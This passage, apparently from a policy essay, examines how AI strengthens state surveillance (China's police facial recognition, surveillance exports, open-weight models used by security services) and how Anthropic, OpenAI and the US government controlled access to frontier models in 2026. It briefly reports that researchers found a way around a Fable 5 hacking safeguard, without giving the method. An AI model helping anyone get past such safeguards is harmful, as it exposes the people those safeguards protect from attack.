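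A growing city might still have both more protests and more money for cameras without one causing the other, so the researchers used weather to isolate the effect of protests. Thunder can keep people at home, but there is no obvious way it would affect police purchases three months later except through its effect on protests. Weather matters most when people are already inclined to protest, so the researchers combined 18 weather measurements with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day. A statistical procedure then chose the combinations that best predicted local unrest.

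Unrest predicted in this way increased purchases even more, by about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Bad weather can also harm the local economy, which might affect police budgets directly, but the result barely changed when the researchers controlled for local income and government revenue.

Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. The AI seems to have replaced some of the officers who watch the streets, though people still had to interpret its results and make arrests.

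The effect on later protest was harder to measure because police buy the most facial recognition where they expect unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause it. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest rose when the weather favoured protest in prefectures with different stocks of police AI. In a prefecture with an average stock, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. Combining AI with high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of weather by more than half, while cameras alone made no clear difference.

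AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no similar effect, so the result does not seem to come from local governments being more modern in general. Past unrest and the career prospects of local leaders did not explain it either. But the researchers could not assign police AI at random, and a police force that buys it may adopt other methods of control at the same time. The estimate is also fairly imprecise. In two of the four main versions of the calculation, it was statistically significant only at the weaker 10 per cent level.

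The study is unusually direct evidence that AI increased a state's ability to control its population. It does not show how many protests facial recognition prevented nationwide, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. The study also shows why recorded unrest can be misleading, because a city may be quiet when people are satisfied or when they expect the police to recognise them.

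### What the police contracts did for the companies

After winning its first police contract in an area with above-average recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of the additional products were for commercial customers. The companies had shown no unusual growth before their contracts.

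Contracts provided money and access to government data, such as street video, that companies could use to train their systems. To check whether any government contract would have had the same effect, the researchers compared police contracts with others from the same politically tense areas. The police contracts led to more software. They also tripled a company's likelihood of starting to export, and the researchers found no sign that companies without contracts suffered.

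This result complicates the hope that repressive governments will fall behind in AI because they frighten inventors and investors. In facial recognition, repression gave developers a large customer and a supply of data. The same may not hold for kinds of AI that depend less on police records.

### Surveillance for export

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, followed the trade abroad. From press releases, news reports and company websites they collected 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 export deals and the United States 215. In the 100 largest economies, the average country made the following number of deals:

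| Exporter | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| All exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much in total, partly because they are richer. The study's finding that autocracies and weak democracies favour surveillance AI means that they were more likely to import it than expected given their wealth and their purchases of other advanced technology. China's exports went disproportionately to such governments, while American exports were not skewed either way after similar adjustments. American companies might conceal embarrassing sales, but excluding the United States from the comparison did not change the results much.

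Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Their imports had not been rising before the unrest, and unrest did not have the same effect on their purchases of other advanced technology or on mature democracies' purchases of surveillance AI. The deals coincided with less fair elections and other signs of declining democracy. Beraja and colleagues interpret the purchases as part of a wider effort to secure control, so the decline cannot be attributed to the technology alone.

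Democracies can misuse these systems too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. It finds similar weaknesses under different forms of government. Officials used administrative records for policing or political punishment, rules failed to deter misuse, and users ignored human checks. A central system could escape oversight because a security agency controlled it, while a system divided among several agencies and companies could leave nobody clearly responsible.

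### Security services with downloaded models

Language models can add to facial recognition by helping officers read what an identified person has written. Armed forces and developers of surveillance tools have already turned to open-weight models for such work. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model to answer military questions, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. A few days later, Meta opened its models to American defence agencies and their contractors.

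In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military tenders had named DeepSeek's models and that the state-owned company Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used one. These reports are stronger evidence of interest than of battlefield use, because a tender shows what an army wants to buy and a newly unveiled vehicle may never reach soldiers.

In February 2025, OpenAI disclosed that it had closed accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool that searched social media for protests in Western countries. The users claimed to send its findings to Chinese security services. OpenAI's investigators believed that the tool ran on Llama. Nobody could withdraw that model the way OpenAI withdrew the users' access to ChatGPT.

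The export data show that many governments want surveillance technology they do not make, and that unrest increases demand. Open release may matter most to governments that could not build a strong language model themselves, because they would need only hardware and a few engineers, not a willing vendor.

Six machines running GLM-5.2 might be enough to process every message sent by ten million people. This rough estimate assumes that each person sends 50 messages a day, each message contains 20 tokens, and each machine can process 20,000 tokens a second. The messages would total ten billion tokens a day. At the Chinese prices given earlier, the six machines would cost about $1.6 million. Among the roughly 5 per cent of Chinese surveillance deals with a known price, the median was $22.5 million.

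The government would still have to obtain the messages. It might order telephone companies to hand them over, but encryption would protect many of them, and an older model would make errors on some of the rest. A government that is content to frighten people might use the system despite these errors. If it arrests people the system flags, knowing that some are innocent, everyone has a reason to write less freely.

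### Finding evidence and getting past censors

Citizens and journalists also use AI against state power. In December 2023 the New York Times trained a system to find bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza. Reporters checked its suggestions by hand and identified 208 craters that matched 2,000-pound bombs, in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety. VFRAME, a project that works with the Syrian Archive, trained software to find cluster munitions in large collections of war video, so investigators did not have to watch all of it.

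AI can also help people avoid censorship. In 2019 researchers at the University of Maryland introduced Geneva, a program that makes small changes to internet traffic, keeps those that get past a censor and combines them into new attempts. It found ways past censors in China, India and Kazakhstan. Censors can block a method once they notice it, but the program can then search for another, much as fibre-optic drones came into use in Ukraine in response to jamming.

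During the 2020 protests in Belarus, the technologist Andrew Maximov published a video of software that he said could identify masked riot police. The threat of exposure might make an officer hesitate, especially one who expects the government to fall. The software could also lead to attacks on people it wrongly identifies.

These examples show that the tools are useful, but none measures their effect on repression the way *AI-tocracy* measures the effect of police purchases. Evidence of an abuse also restrains a government only if somebody, such as a court, a foreign government or the officers themselves, acts on it, whereas a police force that identifies a protester can make the arrest itself.

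### Beyond the device

Drones and facial recognition had different political effects partly because their users need different things:

| Requirement | Armed drone | Facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The location of a target, which another drone can often find | Photographs linked to names, usually from official records |
| Legal powers | Few for rebels who already fight outside the law | Authority to collect records, question people and detain them |
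| Organisation | Pilots, bomb-makers and infantry who can hold captured ground | Analysts, patrols, courts and prisons |
| Industrial supply | A constant flow of replacements | Cameras and computers that last for years |

A state usually has what it needs to use facial recognition, such as a national register to search and the power to detain people, before it buys the software. Citizens with the same software could photograph a police officer, but they would have neither. Equal access to the software would therefore still leave the state much more powerful than its citizens.

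Rebels can assemble more of what drones require than of what surveillance requires, because they can find targets themselves and already have fighters on the ground. They are vulnerable on supply, since an attack drone destroys itself or may not survive many flights, while a surveillance camera keeps working. When China restricted drone parts, Myanmar's resistance soon ran short, while the army could buy from China with official approval.

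A downloaded language model is closer to the camera, because using it does not use it up. Border controls cannot stop a resistance group from copying weights it already has, although the group still needs chips and electricity. But the police also have a copy, and they can use it to analyze intercepted messages, tax files and travel records that the group does not have.

The law can change how much surveillance material the police may use. If a court stops a security service from merging official records, the service can do less surveillance, whichever AI model it uses. The human checks that Sania and colleagues examined failed when users ignored them, so a legal limit works only if someone outside the service can inspect the system and punish violations.

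## What happened when access was restricted in 2026

Someone outside a security service has to enforce the laws that limit it, and the same is true of limits on whoever controls access to a model. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government repeatedly decided who could use some of the world's strongest models. Their decisions are early evidence of who gains control when a developer or a state withholds a capable model, and who can object.

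### Anthropic chooses its partners

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced a partner programme of the same name, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use to find and repair flaws.

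Anthropic set the conditions and chose the partners itself. Maintainers of open-source software could apply, but the company announced no outside body that rejected applicants could appeal to. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation, with members from business and government, might eventually take over such work. In October it was still running the scheme, which by then had three tiers of access for security professionals.

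By mid-April the Trump administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). It also tried to limit access for others. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials cited security and a shortage of computing power when they objected to the plan, which would have brought the number of organisations with access to roughly 120. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing additional partners with the government.

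On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the US government beforehand, but doesn't explain what had changed officials' minds. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. US officials still had doubts about some of the choices, and reportedly thought that a South Korean telecommunications company in the programme was too closely linked to China.

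Supporters saw the limited release as a responsible way to stage access. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. People who never use the model also benefit, since a repaired browser protects everyone who installs the update. The staging follows Forethought's advice on who should get hacking tools first.

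But Forethought also wants independent institutions to be able to check one another. Most of the launch partners were large American companies, and none was a legislature, a court or an opposition party. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most 0.1% of that number.

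Apple and the Linux Foundation have no police powers, so their access adds little to coercive capacity. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, was also using Mythos. Access for such an agency is closer to what coup researchers fear, but Anthropic has published far less about the NSA's use of the model than about its corporate partners' use.

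### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. It gave selected partners Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, and released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from letting foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, use either model without a licence. Lutnick gave no reason but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality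 in that time, it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The company later reported that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order did little to stop a determined attacker, who could use one of those models instead. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by its "recklessness" in responding to the problem (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Some outsiders also blamed the company. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher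 Peter Girnus, who said that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation a new regulation normally needs. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

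The order's legal basis was uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Fable users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code, and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers, so access amounts to handing over the technology. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June to challenge the order.

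The order received little independent review before it was issued. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed it and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments would have a say in an ordinary licence application. Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The company does not say whether they had reached this view before Lutnick sent his letter.

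### How the government lifted the order

The government restored access in two steps:

| Date | Decision | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | Lutnick requires a licence for all foreign nationals | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of approved organisations | More than 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos 5 only) |
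| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models | The public again from 1 July (Fable 5) |

The exemption of 26 June gave Lutnick detailed control over who could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had chosen the partners earlier in the month, but now an annex to a government letter listed them, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign partners had to wait for access, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes the frustration of European officials and other American allies, who had discovered that their defences depended on decisions in Washington.

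The order had also hurt parts of the American security establishment, including the NSA, which lost access to Mythos. More than 120 security and technology professionals asked the government in a letter to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. The order does not fit the simplest version of the coup theory, in which a government keeps the best AI for itself, because it took the model away from the country's own spies as well as everybody else. But it showed that one official could decide within hours whether they had access.

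In return for the model's release, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company would give officials earlier access to important new models, along with technical staff and computing power for testing them. The company also trained a new safety filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but rejected ordinary users' harmless programming requests more often.

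After 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other domestic and foreign partners would regain access to Mythos 5. The government still had influence over who got the model, although its legal control had ended.

### Pressure without an order

OpenAI, without needing a letter, released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick approved the list for Mythos. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that it did so at the administration's request. OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default.

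Cooperation was formally voluntary under an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. Developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight may find it hard to refuse the government's requests.

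Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to avoid a fight with the government. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the risk that the government would turn off Anthropic's models could threaten its share sale. Yet Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

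By September OpenAI was restricting one ability instead of a whole model. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. This leaves the public with most of the model's uses, including those that might help an opposition party or a newspaper, though OpenAI still decides which testers to trust.

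### A supplier refuses the Defense Department

In its dispute with the Defense Department, which began earlier in the year, Anthropic was trying to restrict the government's use of its models. The department wanted its contracts to allow the use of AI models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, after Anthropic rejected the department's terms, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models. In early March the department declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label it usually applies to foreign adversaries. This barred the military from using Anthropic's models, and defence contractors from using them in government work.

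Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress on 30 April that Amodei was an "ideological lunatic" who should not have sole power to decide what the department does (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026)). The objection to sole power is serious because voters can replace a president or elect a Congress that changes the law, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If a supplier can veto a lawful operation, the armed forces depend on its judgement, as Ukraine's depended on Starlink's owner.

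Anthropic argued in court that the government had punished it for refusing to relax its limits. Such limits may also be justified when the law has not caught up with the technology. Davidson suggests that robots that simply obey the president might be legal. If they are, a contract that permits every lawful use would permit them, and a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to their use until Congress acts.

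In March, a federal judge temporarily blocked both the order for all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and parts of the supply-chain designation. The government appealed, and the case was still unresolved in June. The injunction protected Anthropic from some of the punishment but did not make the department accept the company's limits. The department also made agreements with other leading AI companies. A supplier that refuses keeps only its own model out of a surveillance system, and a government with several suppliers can use another's model.

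Anthropic's strongest protection may have been the quality of its model, because the government found it hard to punish a supplier it needed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the designation and use Mythos. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman told Axios that regulating by contract gives enormous power to the agency that negotiates the contract, and that other agencies then look for exceptions.

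Anthropic could refuse only because it had kept its weights private, and the government responded by trying to make that refusal expensive.

### Encryption weaknesses disclosed to one government

Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications, so a way to break it would directly increase a state's capacity for surveillance. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer systems.

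Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the mathematics itself and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

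There is a good case for this secrecy. Replacing encryption across banks, hospitals and telephone networks takes years, and a published method would help attackers long before most organisations had finished. Security researchers usually warn the people who can fix a problem before telling the public.

The US government, however, can exploit such a weakness as well as repair it, and the NSA kept the flaw behind WannaCry secret for years. There is no public evidence that the government has exploited the new weaknesses, but it may have known about them for weeks or longer before other governments, banks and the public did, since the companies found them "in recent months". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid after a briefing from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Even a close ally relied on Washington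 for details of a problem in systems it uses.

Partial disclosure also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled financial markets before the companies and the administration coordinated their statements. Outside cryptographers could not resolve the disagreement by examining the methods.

The head start may not last. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they acknowledge in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are doing such research too. One of those laboratories could find the same weaknesses and tell only its own government. The head start therefore helps the public only if organisations replace their encryption before that happens.

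### Could fair institutions disperse the power?

Amodei rejects the choice between handing AI to a few companies and politicians and distributing it to everyone. In his August post, he compared good regulation with the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice. He wrote that institutions at their best "vest power in ideas rather than people". He argued that rules can constrain the leading companies while leaving smaller ones alone. California's AI safety law SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also liked a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body similar to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers on behalf of their industry.

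In an essay published in June, before the export-control order, Amodei proposed letting the government block a model that an independent assessment found too dangerous. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his conditions. The government could block a model only over the risk of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, or automated research that could speed up those dangers, and there would be protection against political favouritism. When the order came, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

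The comparison with courts suggests how to judge the decisions of 2026. A judge has no stake in the case, applies published law, hears both sides and gives reasons, and the loser can usually appeal. Few of the year's decisions came close:

| Decision | Who made it | Basis | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of Mythos partners | Anthropic, under some pressure from the White House | The company's own criteria | None announced |
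| Supply-chain designation | Defense Department | National security powers | A federal judge blocked parts of it |
| Ban on foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce secretary | Export law, applied in a private letter | None beforehand; a lawsuit and questions in Congress afterwards |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI and the administration | A government request | None announced |
| Secrecy about the encryption methods | Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government | Consultation between them | None announced |

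This record is evidence against assuming that restriction will be fair by default, though it does not refute Amodei, because the institutions he wants mostly did not exist. Without a settled process, power went first to the company that had the model and then to the official who could shut it down. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. The Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

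Kessler's side has a point that a court may take months, while a dangerous model can spread in a day. A statute could allow an emergency order that expires within days unless the government persuades a judge to extend it. Judges would still depend on experts, many of whom work for the government or the companies.

These cases come from nine months in one country, under one administration, and most involve the same company. Much of the evidence comes from participants who were trying to win lawsuits or sell shares. The June letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained it, and it is still unclear what satisfied the government in the end. Nobody knows how many attacks the restrictions prevented. The cases are therefore poor evidence of how often restricted access leads to abuse, but one example is enough to show that a government can take control of a hosted model from its developer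 in an evening.

Fair institutions would also have to restrain the developers. Anthropic filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, but those shareholders would have almost no control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

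The founders have each promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but this would not reduce their vote. If they together owned 10 per cent of Anthropic, they would be left with 2 per cent and could still outvote everyone else. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, so it could eventually rest with three people.

Under this structure, investors cannot force the company to release a dangerous model for profit, and a hostile buyer cannot take it over by collecting shares. Trustees without stock also have less reason to put the share price first. But the founders' share gives power to particular people, which Amodei says good institutions avoid, and the company can amend the trust's powers. The structure determines who governs Anthropic, but a hospital that the company refuses to admit to its security programme still has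 nowhere to appeal.
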